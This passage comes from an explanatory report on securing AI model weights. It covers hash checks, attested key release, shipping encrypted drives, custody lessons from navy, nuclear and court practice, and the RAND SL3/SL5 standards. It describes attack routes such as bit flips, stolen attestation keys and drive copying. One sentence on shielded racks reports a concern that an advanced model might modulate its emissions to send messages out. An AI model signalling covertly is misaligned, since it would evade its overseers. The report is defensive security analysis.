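Checking the file inside a TEE closes part of this gap. Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models, says that its TEE compares the weights with a published hash as it loads them and rejects any that don't match. This stops the machine's operator from substituting a different file. But this check, too, covers data only as it comes off the disk, so changes made later in memory need another defence.

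Very small changes in memory can ruin a model. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an image classifier and cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* (Tom's Hardware) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut another model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% by flipping one bit in a GPU's memory.

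Rahaman and colleagues propose detecting such changes by monitoring the model while it runs. Counters in the chip measure patterns in each layer's output, and a small classifier labels them normal or abnormal. The team reports that detection accuracy is up to 98% on image models and 74% to 95% on language models, and that answers take about 10% longer. This method is much less reliable than a hash, but a hash taken at loading can't detect these changes.

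### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

An owner who sends weights to a customer's data centre can encrypt them and withhold the key until the customer's machine proves it meets agreed conditions. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI software inside TEEs, published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange between the customer's software and a key broker, the service that holds the key.

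| Step | What happens | Why it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The customer's software asks the broker for a value that is valid only once | An attacker could otherwise reuse an old report from a genuine machine |
| Evidence | The processor, and the GPU if the owner requires it, produce signed reports tied to that value, a measurement of the running software and a transport key | The broker needs to know what is running and where to send the weights' key |
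| Check | The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether the report is recent and whether anyone has revoked the hardware's credentials | A machine could otherwise use forged or withdrawn credentials |
| Release | The broker encrypts the weights' key so that only the approved software can open it | Someone could otherwise intercept the key on its way |

If any check fails, the broker withholds the key. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar procedure and lists reasons to refuse, including unexpected firmware (the software built into hardware), disabled security features and a GPU in an unapproved state.

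Refusing the key is like withholding the key to a drive that arrives with a torn seal, except that it happens automatically. It prevents the theft because the customer still has only ciphertext. A program that refuses to load an altered model protects users from sabotage but has no effect on a thief's copy.

A mistaken refusal also does less harm than a mistaken erasure. A routine firmware update might change a machine's measurements and make the broker refuse to release the key, but the broker would still have it, and the machine could try again once the owner had approved the update. The customer would lose some working time, which could still be serious for a hospital or a bank.

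The broker becomes a target. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says this kind of system does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, who could approve a machine that should be rejected. In Nvidia's procedure, the owner uploads the keys to an on-premises key management system. If the premises belong to the customer, the owner must also protect that system from the customer's staff.

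### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If so, the procedure works with real hardware from all three companies, but this does not show that it can withstand an attack. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical results across 5,948 files. Matching builds help show that nobody secretly added code to one of them, but both would contain any flaw in the design.

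The public version tests much less. Its introductory example runs the broker and the customer's software as one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in its test suite pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them confirms that the code follows its own rules. An owner who wants to know whether a particular server can protect the weights has to test that server.

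### After the broker releases the key

The Weight Custody Manifest also lets the owner withdraw access, for example if the customer's machine no longer meets the conditions. The broker can then refuse the next request for the key, but a machine that already has the key can keep using it until it restarts or its software shuts the model down.

Withdrawing access doesn't stop an attacker from using weights he has already copied. Suppose the broker releases the key on Monday, an attacker copies the plaintext weights on Tuesday through a flaw in the software that runs the model, and the owner withdraws access on Wednesday. The attacker can keep using the weights without contacting the broker again. The same is true if he copied the key and already has the ciphertext. Nvidia lists flaws in the software that runs the model and physical attacks among the threats its design does not protect against.

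An attacker with a stolen attestation key, like those extracted in the memory-bus studies, can pass the check before the owner has any reason to withdraw access. The attacker signs a false report containing the broker's new challenge and their own transport key, so the broker encrypts the weights' key in a form the attacker can decrypt. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE acknowledges the problem.

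The weights' owner may have little chance of noticing the theft, because the attacker could be the customer. He could extract the attestation key from a processor he owns, in his own building, then request weights his contract allows him to run. The broker's log would show an ordinary release to an approved customer.

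## How can weights be shipped on physical media?

An owner who encrypts weights and withholds the key can send the ciphertext by any route, including on a drive carried by courier. Companies already ship data on physical devices from sites with limited bandwidth or an intermittent connection. Amazon offered a 210 TB device for this purpose, according to Data Center Dynamics. An AI company might also ship drives because it has deliberately made its own connection slow.

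### Why carry weights by hand?

The draft SL5 standard puts every system that works directly with the most sensitive weights inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network in a single building. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to prevent theft even when nobody notices the attempt. Transfers too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

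The draft does not set a rate. Each organisation chooses one to suit the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Take 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), purely as an example. A 2 TB model contains 16 trillion bits, so sending it would take

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds,

or about 185 days. A courier who takes two days delivers the same data at an average of 93 Mbit/s.

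This example rate may be too high, because by RAND's rule of thumb a thief may need only a tenth of the file, which would take 18.5 days to transfer out. RAND's proposed cap of 400 kilobytes an hour is less than a thousandth of the example rate.

The rule is hardest to follow for companies that train one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could do this once a day on physical media, which would mean hundreds of shipments a year. They leave open whether anyone could secure a long-distance network link well enough against a capable state to make the shipments unnecessary.

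Shipping a drive also gives up some of the protection the limit provides. A thief who has the drive needs to get only the 32-byte key past the boundary instead of 2 TB, and the key would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond.

### A shipment from start to finish

The SL5 rule calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" on the media but doesn't list them. For an owner sending a 2 TB model to a second enclave two days away, a complete procedure could look like this.

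1. Encrypt, hash and sign the weights. Staff encrypt them under a new key, which they use only for this shipment, and write nothing but ciphertext to the drive. They hash the encrypted parts, so that the recipient can check them without the key, and sign the list of hashes. The encryption provides confidentiality, and the hashes and signature are tamper-evident. If someone writes a readable copy to the drive by mistake, only the case and the couriers protect the model.

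2. Keep the key elsewhere. It stays at the sending site in an HSM, which is tamper-resistant and may also be tamper-responsive. Two people have to approve its use. The draft standard expects dual authorisation for operations on weights, and one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. If someone packs the key with the drive, whoever steals the case has the model.

3. Seal the case and photograph the seal. The case should also cover the drive's connector. The photographs travel separately. This protection is tamper-evident, and Johnston's tests suggest that a practised thief could often defeat it. He would then have the ciphertext without the owner knowing.

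4. Record each hand-over. The people handing over and receiving the case check the seal together and sign for the time, place and condition. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends chain-of-custody tracking for decommissioned hardware, to stop people recovering weights from discarded or relocated equipment. The record is also tamper-evident, because it can reveal hours that nobody can account for. If an entry is missing, the owner should assume that someone opened the case.

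5. Transport the case under two-person control. Two couriers stay with it for the whole journey, as they do with some government cipher keys. This makes the shipment more tamper-resistant, since a thief has to bribe or overpower both of them. The draft standard already requires two authorised people to be present in the rooms where staff can reach the weights. If the couriers fail, the thief gets a drive without a key.

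6. Inspect and verify the drive on arrival. An inspector compares the seal with the photographs and checks the drive's serial number before anyone plugs it in. Staff then connect the drive to an isolated machine and check the signature and hashes. These checks are tamper-evident. If they miss an attack, the owner will release a key that he should have withheld.

7. Release the key. The sender's HSM encrypts it for one particular machine in the destination enclave, after that machine has proved what software it is running. Until now, the owner could cancel the shipment and lose only a drive. Withholding the key is an organisational response. If the destination machine is compromised, the thief can copy the readable weights and the earlier steps no longer help.

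8. Erase the drive and account for every copy. The destination encrypts the weights again under its own key, and both sites destroy the shipment key. This is cryptographic erasure, carried out by people instead of a sensor. Staff then wipe or destroy the drive and check off every other copy, including backups and temporary files. If a copy of the shipment key survives, any ciphertext that a thief kept is still a risk.

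After a false alarm, such as a courier accidentally tearing a seal, the owner only has to send another drive, which delays delivery by a few days. An erasing circuit inside the case would add little because the case contains no key to erase.

### Stolen, copied or replaced

A thief could keep the drive, copy it and return it, or swap it for a device of his own. He gets the ciphertext in all three cases, but what the recipient sees is different in each.

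| Event | What the recipient can notice | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| The thief keeps the drive | The drive does not arrive | Destroy the shipment key and send a new drive under a new key |
| The thief copies the drive and returns it | Perhaps a damaged seal or a gap in the record; every hash matches | The same, if anyone notices; otherwise, destroying the key after delivery limits the harm |
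| The thief substitutes a malicious device | Perhaps a wrong serial number or an altered case; the hashes may still match | Withhold the key and examine the device away from the enclave |

An obvious theft of the shipped media does the least harm. The owner knows at once that someone else has the ciphertext, and the only working keys are still in the owner's hardware security module (HSM).

A copied drive is more dangerous because delivery may continue as normal. The owner then sends the key to the destination, which gives the thief a reason to attack the destination too, since that key also decrypts the copy. Promptly destroying the shipment key limits this opportunity to roughly the time needed to decrypt and re-encrypt the weights, perhaps an hour or two, but does not help if the thief obtains the key in that time.

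A drive contains a small processor with its own software, and an altered drive might attack the computer it is plugged into at the destination. Matching hashes do not rule this out, because the thief can copy the genuine ciphertext onto it. The signature identifies who produced the data, but it cannot show whether the drive has been altered.

The recipient can keep the delivered drive out of the enclave by connecting it to the isolated machine, copying the ciphertext to a drive of their own and taking only that drive inside. The enclave has to check the signature and hashes again, because a malicious drive could have tampered with the machine that made the first check. For critical hardware, the draft standard also recommends physical inspection before first use, including X-rays and electrical tests. The standard's ban on wireless equipment and its radio shielding would make it harder for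 a hidden transmitter to send anything out.

### Transfer appliances from cloud companies

Cloud companies have turned much of this procedure into a product, the transfer appliance. This is a rugged storage device that a customer borrows, fills with data and sends back to the company, which uploads the contents to its cloud. AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google and Microsoft (with its Azure Data Box) have all offered one.

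AWS has largely left the market for shippable storage devices. Since 7 November 2025, it has supplied Snowball Edge devices only to existing customers, and it offers new customers no other device in that product family. It suggests online transfer, partner companies or its Data Transfer Terminals, which are rooms where customers plug in their own drives and upload over a fast connection. AWS (2026) announced six more locations in February, bringing the total to ten. In ITPro's *AWS opens physical sites for fast data uploads*, an AWS employee says building staff escort customers to a room that may have no AWS signs, to keep the location as secret as possible. The listed price was $300 an hour for transfers within the United States.

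Using a terminal makes the customer responsible for encrypting, sealing and transporting the drive, but also lets them take it home afterwards without ever handing it to a carrier.

Google Cloud says its Transfer Appliance encrypts data with AES-256, using keys that the customer manages through Google's key service. According to TechTarget's *Google Transfer Appliance*, the device has a tamper-resistant case and a trusted platform module, and its shipping case carries tamper-evident tags. When the appliance arrives, the customer runs a Google program that uses attestation to check it before loading any data. This check matters because someone who altered the empty appliance on its way to the customer might be able to record the weights as they were loaded.

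After the upload, Google erases the drives cryptographically. Google Cloud's *Security and encryption* adds that the company physically destroys any drive too damaged to erase, and that customers can request a certificate of erasure within four weeks. The certificate is Google's statement, so it is only as reliable as Google's records. A customer who also destroys the key needs the certificate less.

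Almost all of this information comes from the makers or from trade journalists covering their products. It is good evidence of how the companies designed the devices, but not of how long a case would withstand an attack or how often an inspector would spot a replaced tag. Cryptographers have tested AES-256 publicly for decades. A buyer who wants similar confidence in the case, the tags and the attestation should ask for the results of independent attacks on the current version of the device.

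The appliances also suit only some shipments of weights. They carry data into the cloud company's data centres, where the company also runs the key service. An owner who trusts that company to run the model may accept this. Using an appliance to move weights between two of the owner's enclaves would involve an outside party that the SL5 design otherwise keeps away from the weights.

### Thieves who do not mind being noticed

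In August 2026, Wired reporters Paresh Dave and Aarian Marshall described two thefts of data centre equipment in which criminals had apparently rammed security escorts. Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) quotes their account. Both trucks were travelling from Silicon Valley to Southern California, each followed by a private escort car. One driver hit an escort from behind and fled, and another nudged the second escort into a spin. The trucks drove on and never reached their destinations.

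The evidence for these two cases is mostly second-hand. Wired's main source was Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant and former detective, who had heard about them from police. TechSpot reports that Wired could not verify the thefts independently because Pachuca withheld identifying details. *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (Tom's Hardware) adds that Wired sought confirmation from five police agencies without success. Two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks, one from an escort company and one from police.

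International Business Times UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* relays a later NBC News account of two similar rammings. One load, worth $13 million, was bound for Georgia with off-duty police officers among its escorts. The other, worth about $10 million, was bound for Texas. The destinations differ from those in Wired's report, but Pachuca was a source for both reports, so it is unclear how many separate thefts there were.

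Cargo thieves are taking more valuable goods. The tracking firm CargoNet counted 677 cargo thefts of all kinds in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. Resale prices help explain thieves' interest in AI hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, an Nvidia server that costs about $550,000 in the United States sells for over $1.1 million in China because US export controls restrict the supply.

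These reports describe thefts of servers, switches, cables, memory and drives, apparently on their way to new data centres. None mentions model weights, and such equipment would not normally contain a model yet. The thefts are evidence that some criminals will openly attack a guarded shipment, but not that anyone has done so to get weights. A seal would not have deterred these attackers, who did not try to hide what they were doing.

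The thieves' methods also expose weaknesses in transport and hand-over. Investigators suspect that the truck drivers in Wired's cases were involved. If so, an escort in a separate car was a poor substitute for two-person control, because once the thieves disabled the car, the cargo was left with their accomplice. A second trusted courier travelling with the drive would at least be harder to separate from it.

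Thieves can also collect cargo without violence. TechSpot describes criminals who break into a trucking company's email account, or buy its federal registration number, and then book loads in its name. The California Highway Patrol says thieves used falsified carrier documents to take eight pallets of server switches made for Meta. In such a case, the custody record could show a normal hand-over, with a signature, a time and an intact seal. The sender therefore has to confirm the courier's identity through a separate channel, using details arranged before the courier arrives.

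Trackers can mislead the owner too. In the theft of the load bound for Texas, investigators found that someone had apparently faked the location data. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that this kept people and automated systems from noticing anything wrong. If an owner waits for a tracker alarm before cancelling a key, the thief may already have had the drive for many hours. Keeping the key at the sending site until the inspection is over protects the weights even if the tracker shows nothing wrong.

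Hijackers who want hardware could get weights by accident if they steal a used server that its owner moved without wiping. They might then sell the drives to someone who knows to look for weights. Before moving a server, the owner should remove its encryption keys and make sure its drives contain only ciphertext.

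## What do custody systems do when a seal or record is broken?

Organisations that guard military cipher keys, nuclear material and court evidence have had rules for decades on what to do when a seal is torn or a hand-over is missing from the record. Their rules differ because the possible harm differs. A navy can replace a key, nuclear inspectors can measure the material again, and a judge can exclude a piece of evidence.

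### Military cipher keys

Ships that exchange encrypted messages need matching keys, so a navy has to deliver the keys in advance and guard them until use. Couriers once carried paper keys in what *Tamper Resistance* calls "tattle-tale containers", which were designed to show if they had been opened. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) still covered paper tape keys in canisters as well as electronic keys. A canister could hold 31 segments, one for each day of a month.

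Under these rules, top-secret keys needed two-person integrity from receipt to destruction. Whenever anyone handled such a key, at least two authorised people had to keep it and each other in view. Each had to be able to recognise an incorrect procedure, an ability banks could not expect of the guards who accompanied their maintenance engineers. When nobody was handling the key, it stayed in a safe with two combinations, and no one person was allowed to know both. Units in the field were exempt, and keys classified secret or lower did not normally need a second person.

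Many things besides a torn seal counted as a break. Staff had to report a damaged inner wrapper, a canister with signs of tampering, a key removed from its packaging without a record of the removal, and any time one person was alone with a top-secret key. If an item's transfer or destruction record was missing, the Navy considered the item lost. If one person learned both combinations to a safe, staff had to change them, check the contents against the inventory and report the incident, even if nothing was missing.

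The rules required more evidence of an incident when a device had erased itself. The manual listed an unexplained erasure as an incident only when there were other signs of unauthorised access. This avoids a report every time a flat battery causes an erasure, but it could miss an attacker whose only trace was the erasure.

Staff who suspected tampering had to wrap and seal the item together with its packaging, put it in the most restricted storage they had, and leave it there until the National Security Agency (NSA) sent instructions. This preserved the evidence and kept a suspect key out of use. If they suspected a hidden listening device, they had to avoid discussing it nearby or doing anything else that might alert whoever had planted it.

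The deadline for the first report ran from the discovery of the incident and depended on what was at risk.

| What the incident involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| A key in use or due for use within 15 days; or theft, tampering, espionage or unauthorised copying | 24 hours |
| A key due for later use, a reserve key or a key already replaced | 48 hours |
| Anything else | 72 hours |

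A key that had already been replaced still mattered, presumably because an enemy might have recorded the messages that key protected. An investigation in progress did not extend the deadlines. The authority responsible for the key then had ten working days to assess the incident. If it concluded that the key was compromised, it had to start recovery measures, which could include emergency replacement of the key.

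The manual also advised against disciplining people for reporting an incident unless they had caused it through wilful or gross neglect. This makes it easier to report a doubtful seal, which inspectors are often reluctant to do. Accounts that hold keys are still inspected, and STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a copy of a US defence checklist, warns that leaving findings unresolved may lead to the loss or compromise of keys.

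### How John Walker defeated the system

John Walker was a US Navy warrant officer who sold keys and other secrets to the Soviet Union. His job gave him access to the keys, so he could copy them without breaking in and leave the originals in place.

Laura Heath studied the case in a 2005 master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College. She concluded that the Navy's auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory" of detecting illicit copying (abstract reproduced in Whitecaps, 2005). Such an audit compares the inventory with the safe's contents, and Walker's copying changed neither. Heath also found that far too many people had access to the keys, that background investigations were cursory and often late, and that responsibility was split among so many organisations that gaps developed between them.

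The Navy replaced its keys regularly, which limits how many messages an enemy can read with one stolen key. Replacing them gave little protection against Walker, who could copy the new keys as they arrived.

Schneier on Security's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* quotes Heath's account that Walker, his brother, his son and a friend compromised Navy cipher systems and other classified information from 1967 to 1985, including the system that carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that the spying had given Moscow access to weapons and sensor data and to naval tactics, according to EagleSpeak's *Spy Tale* (2010). Weinberger's conclusion covers everything Walker sold, so it does not show how much of the harm came from the keys alone.

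The Navy's own controls did not expose the ring. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, which arrested him in 1985.

A navy can recover if it learns of a compromise early enough. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany were each reading some of the other's naval messages. A 1989 article from the U.S. Naval Institute recounts that the British deduced that their messages were being read and introduced a better cipher, which defeated the German codebreakers. The Germans remained generally unaware that their own messages were being read, so they had no reason to make a similar change, and the Allies kept reading them.

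After the Walker case, engineers paid more attention to protecting keys in transit, according to *Tamper Resistance*. When electronic distribution arrived, staff typically loaded keys into equipment with a "fill gun", a portable device that dispenses them in a controlled way. Today a courier usually carries keys on a smartcard or similar chip. Someone with a camera can copy a paper key in seconds, but copying one from a well-designed chip requires attacking the chip.

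Two-person integrity addresses the insider more directly. Under the 2017 rules, Walker would have needed to deceive a trained colleague or recruit one with access to the same keys. That would have been harder than acting alone, but he did recruit three other people. The manual also required staff to review the audit logs of key-handling equipment at least twice a year, so an unauthorised copy that appeared only in a log could go unnoticed for up to six months.

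### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The state being checked may own the building, employ the guards and write the records, so the agency relies mainly on counting and measuring the material, and uses seals and cameras in support.

Inspectors compare the amount that should be present with the amount they find:

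material unaccounted for = (starting stock + additions − removals) − stock found.

A plant that starts with 100 kg of material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg. If the next count finds 109.7 kg, 0.3 kg is unaccounted for. A site that stores separate items, such as fuel assemblies, should have a difference of zero. A plant that processes powder or liquid will usually have a small difference because no measurement is exact, so the inspectors calculate whether measurement error could explain it.

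With seals and cameras, inspectors have to repeat these measurements less often. If they show that nobody has opened a container since the last check, inspectors can still rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* explains that inspectors must examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself. When the contents are difficult to measure again, the agency normally uses two containment or surveillance measures. A state might try to falsify the count by substituting dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection.

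The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases the timing of its inspections partly on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists these estimates alongside "timeliness goals", the target times for detecting a sudden diversion. The 2022 edition gives the same conversion times.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
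|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency applied these goals to states where it had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity, and it could allow longer intervals elsewhere.

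The two columns match only loosely. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection might finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. But the estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The agency's counts could also miss a diversion, since in 2001 it planned them to have either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting one, depending on the level of assurance it wanted.

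The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats a seal as a possible anomaly if it is missing, broken without explanation, or removed by someone outside the agency. If a facility breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency, the IAEA expects to be told by the fastest means available. Before concluding that any nuclear material is missing, inspectors verify the material itself, for example by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation or sending samples to a laboratory. They can check used fuel in a storage pool from above by looking for the blue glow it produces in water.

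If all the material is there, the inspectors can apply a new seal. If some is missing, or the state refuses access, the agency may be unable to conclude that the state has diverted nothing. Its governing board can report to the UN Security Council that a state has broken its obligations. The agency cannot seize the material, so stopping the state is up to other governments.

This system can tolerate imperfect seals better than a voting machine, because a state that defeats a seal still has to get past the cameras and the next measurement.

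### Evidence in US federal courts

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party presenting an item must offer enough proof for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Parties often use a record of custody hand-overs as that proof when the item is easy to alter or swap, such as a bag of powder or a hard drive.

An investigator usually copies an entire hard drive through a device that prevents changes to the original, then hashes the original and the copy and records both results. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard for handling digital evidence, calls for a custody record of who had access to the evidence, when, where and why. The record should also list any unavoidable changes and who was responsible for them. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) has let a qualified person certify in writing that a copy is authentic, typically because its hash matches the original's.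 The other side can still challenge the certificate.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court noted that a gap in the custody record normally affects how much weight the evidence deserves rather than whether the jury may see it. The defence can tell the jury about the gap and argue that someone could have altered the item. The judge can exclude the item if there is too little proof that it is genuine.

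A missing custody entry does much less damage when an earlier hash can show that the evidence is unchanged. Suppose a seized drive spends one night in an unlocked office and nobody records who was there. If the investigator hashed the drive before that night and the hash still matches, nobody has changed its contents. Without that earlier hash, the defence could plausibly argue that someone planted a file.

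Federal civil courts have a separate rule for lost electronic information, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It applies when a party should have preserved the information but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before imposing the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party.

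These decisions can wait until the case reaches court, perhaps years after the gap occurred. Copying matters much less than alteration. If someone secretly copied the drive during its night in the office, that might harm its owner's privacy, but it would not change the drive's value as evidence.

### Do the same remedies work for model weights?

The table compares the three systems with an owner who finds signs that someone has had access to readable weights.

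| What is protected | What counts as a break | Who acts, and when | What can limit or undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher keys (US Navy, 2017) | Signs of tampering, a missing record or one person alone with a top-secret key | Staff report within 24 to 72 hours; the key's controlling authority decides on replacement | A new key protects later messages |
| Nuclear material (IAEA) | A damaged or missing seal, or a difference that measurement error cannot explain | The facility notifies the agency; inspectors verify the material | Inspectors may find the loss before the state completes a weapon |
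| Evidence (US federal courts) | A gap in the record or a hash that does not match | The parties argue and a judge decides, before or during the trial | The jury gives the item less weight, or the judge excludes it |
| Readable model weights | Unexplained access to a drive, server or key | The owner, before the copying ends | Stopping the copying; afterwards, only recovering every copy |

The Navy's rule of treating a missing custody record as a loss works well for encrypted weights whose key the owner has not yet released, because the remedy takes only another drive and a few days. If the weights are readable, the same rule would require the owner to write off the whole model over a doubtful record, so the owner may be tempted to look for an innocent explanation instead.

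The Navy's reporting deadlines would also be too slow to interrupt the copying. The shortest is 24 hours, and a thief can copy 2 TB to a drive in little more than an hour. If the key to a shipment is still at the sending site, a day's delay does no harm as long as nobody releases the key in the meantime.

Heath's criticism of the Navy's audits applies to weights without any adjustment. Suppose an owner has three authorised copies of a model, makes one more and destroys one. The IAEA's formula gives

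(3 + 1 − 1) − 3 = 0 copies unaccounted for,

and the answer is still zero if a member of staff has secretly made another copy and taken it home. Counting drives is still worthwhile because it can reveal that someone has stolen one. But an owner worried about copying needs controls on access, such as a second trained person who watches whenever anyone can reach readable weights.

If a camera beside a container of plutonium fails for an hour, nuclear inspectors can also settle doubts by measuring the plutonium again. The owner of model weights has no equivalent test when a camera beside a server fails, because copying the weights does not change them. Such incidents may stay unresolved for years, so the owner needs to decide in advance how much doubt justifies acting.

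The IAEA can also install radiation monitors at a building's exits to detect passing nuclear material. Model weights emit nothing that identifies them, so a guard can't tell from the outside whether a drive contains a model. A thief can also encrypt the stolen copy so that its contents look random.

Conversion time is the biggest difference. A thief who already has suitable computers only needs to load the weights. At 5 GB a second, loading 2 TB takes 400 seconds, about 1/1,500 of the seven days at the bottom of the IAEA's range for plutonium metal. Human inspections can't be that frequent. A thief who still has to find suitable computers would take longer, but the owner can't count on the delay.

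Encryption gives weights something like a conversion time, because a thief who has only the ciphertext must get the key before he can use the model. The IAEA can estimate how long metalworking takes, but the owner of the weights has no comparable way to estimate how long a key will stay secret. The thief may never get it, or he may get it the same day from a careless administrator. Destroying every copy of the key removes that risk for the stolen ciphertext. The IAEA has no equivalent measure, because it cannot make missing plutonium useless from a distance.

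Excluding a doubtful copy of the weights, as a judge excludes a doubtful exhibit, deals with alteration but not theft, because the thief still has a copy. A court might order a company to stop using a stolen model and delete it, but the order would do little against a thief who is anonymous or beyond the court's reach. To get such an order, the owner would have to show that the model is the stolen one. Hashes and custody records made before the theft could serve as evidence, so the owner should keep them where a thief could not alter them.

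## What do standards and designs for AI data centres require?

Rules written for model weights are much newer than the custody rules that the Navy, the IAEA and the courts refined over decades. The main rules for weights use a scale that RAND introduced in 2024, which ranks a developer's security by the strongest attackers the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
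|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. The experts estimated how feasible each method of attack would be for each kind of attacker, and RAND averaged their scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and they sometimes disagreed significantly. A level is therefore an informed estimate of who could steal the weights, and a developer can claim one without anyone having tested its data centre by attacking it.

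RAND proposed copy-resistant interfaces as part of SL3, in addition to TEEs and a cap on a server's output. An engineer could use such an interface to query the model or measure its performance without being able to read the whole weight file. Most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole file. In its online guide, RAND advises developers to admit only authorised staff to areas with sensitive data. RAND also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. These measures do little against an authorised technician who opens a running server.

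In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 controls for reaching that level. The researchers adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to address 31 attack methods they consider highly feasible. They designed the controls for a company to introduce in stages within six to twelve months. SL3 is a realistic near-term target, but a state could still steal the weights of a company that meets it.

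The catalogue's basic control on tampering, SR-9, is a single sentence that requires an organisation to run a tamper protection programme. How strict it is depends on what each standard adds, and the draft SL5 standard, which builds on the same catalogue, adds a lot.

Other organisations are still identifying gaps in existing rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that AI data centres concentrate an unprecedented amount of value and attract states and sophisticated insiders. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft from July, also looks for gaps and makes basic recommendations.

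### How the SL5 draft protects a building

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft for a task force of AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They aim for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The March 2026 text has 43 controls, as does an online copy that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June. SL3 has 262 controls, but SL5 is no easier to meet because a company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

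The outer layer is the Red Zone, a hardened area modelled on the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling are continuous, it contains no wireless devices, and pairs of interlocking doors stop one person from following another in. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. A member of the most thoroughly vetted group must constantly escort anyone outside that group, including a supplier's repair engineer.

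Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. If sensitive material is accessible in the room, security staff have five minutes to respond to an alarm. If it is in approved containers while the room is empty, they have 15. At 500 megabytes a second, a thief who starts copying readable weights as soon as the alarm sounds could take

300 seconds × 0.5 GB = 150 GB in five minutes, or
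900 seconds × 0.5 GB = 450 GB in 15 minutes.

By RAND's rule of thumb, stealing 200 GB of a 2 TB model may be enough to matter. Only the faster response could therefore stop this thief in time. An insider with permission to be in the room might not set off an alarm.

The next layer is a shielded rack, which the draft requires for machines that process the most sensitive models. The rack must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, so that nobody outside can learn secrets from the machines' emissions. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary those emissions to send messages out. Shielding by itself doesn't protect against tampering, because it doesn't stop or detect someone who opens the door.

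The innermost layer is the AI accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model. Under the draft, weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted and become readable only inside it. The accelerator must block the server from accessing the accelerator's memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring that access. If a chip did this properly, an attacker who tapped the server's memory, as in the 2025 memory-bus studies, should find only ciphertext.

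Commercial accelerators fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, still rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory and check their code. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator controls its own memory and nobody has to trust the main processor, which suggests the approach is feasible. But chipmakers have to design such features into the silicon before production, which takes years. The draft lists the timely supply of suitable accelerators as an open question.

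### Why erasure is optional at SL5

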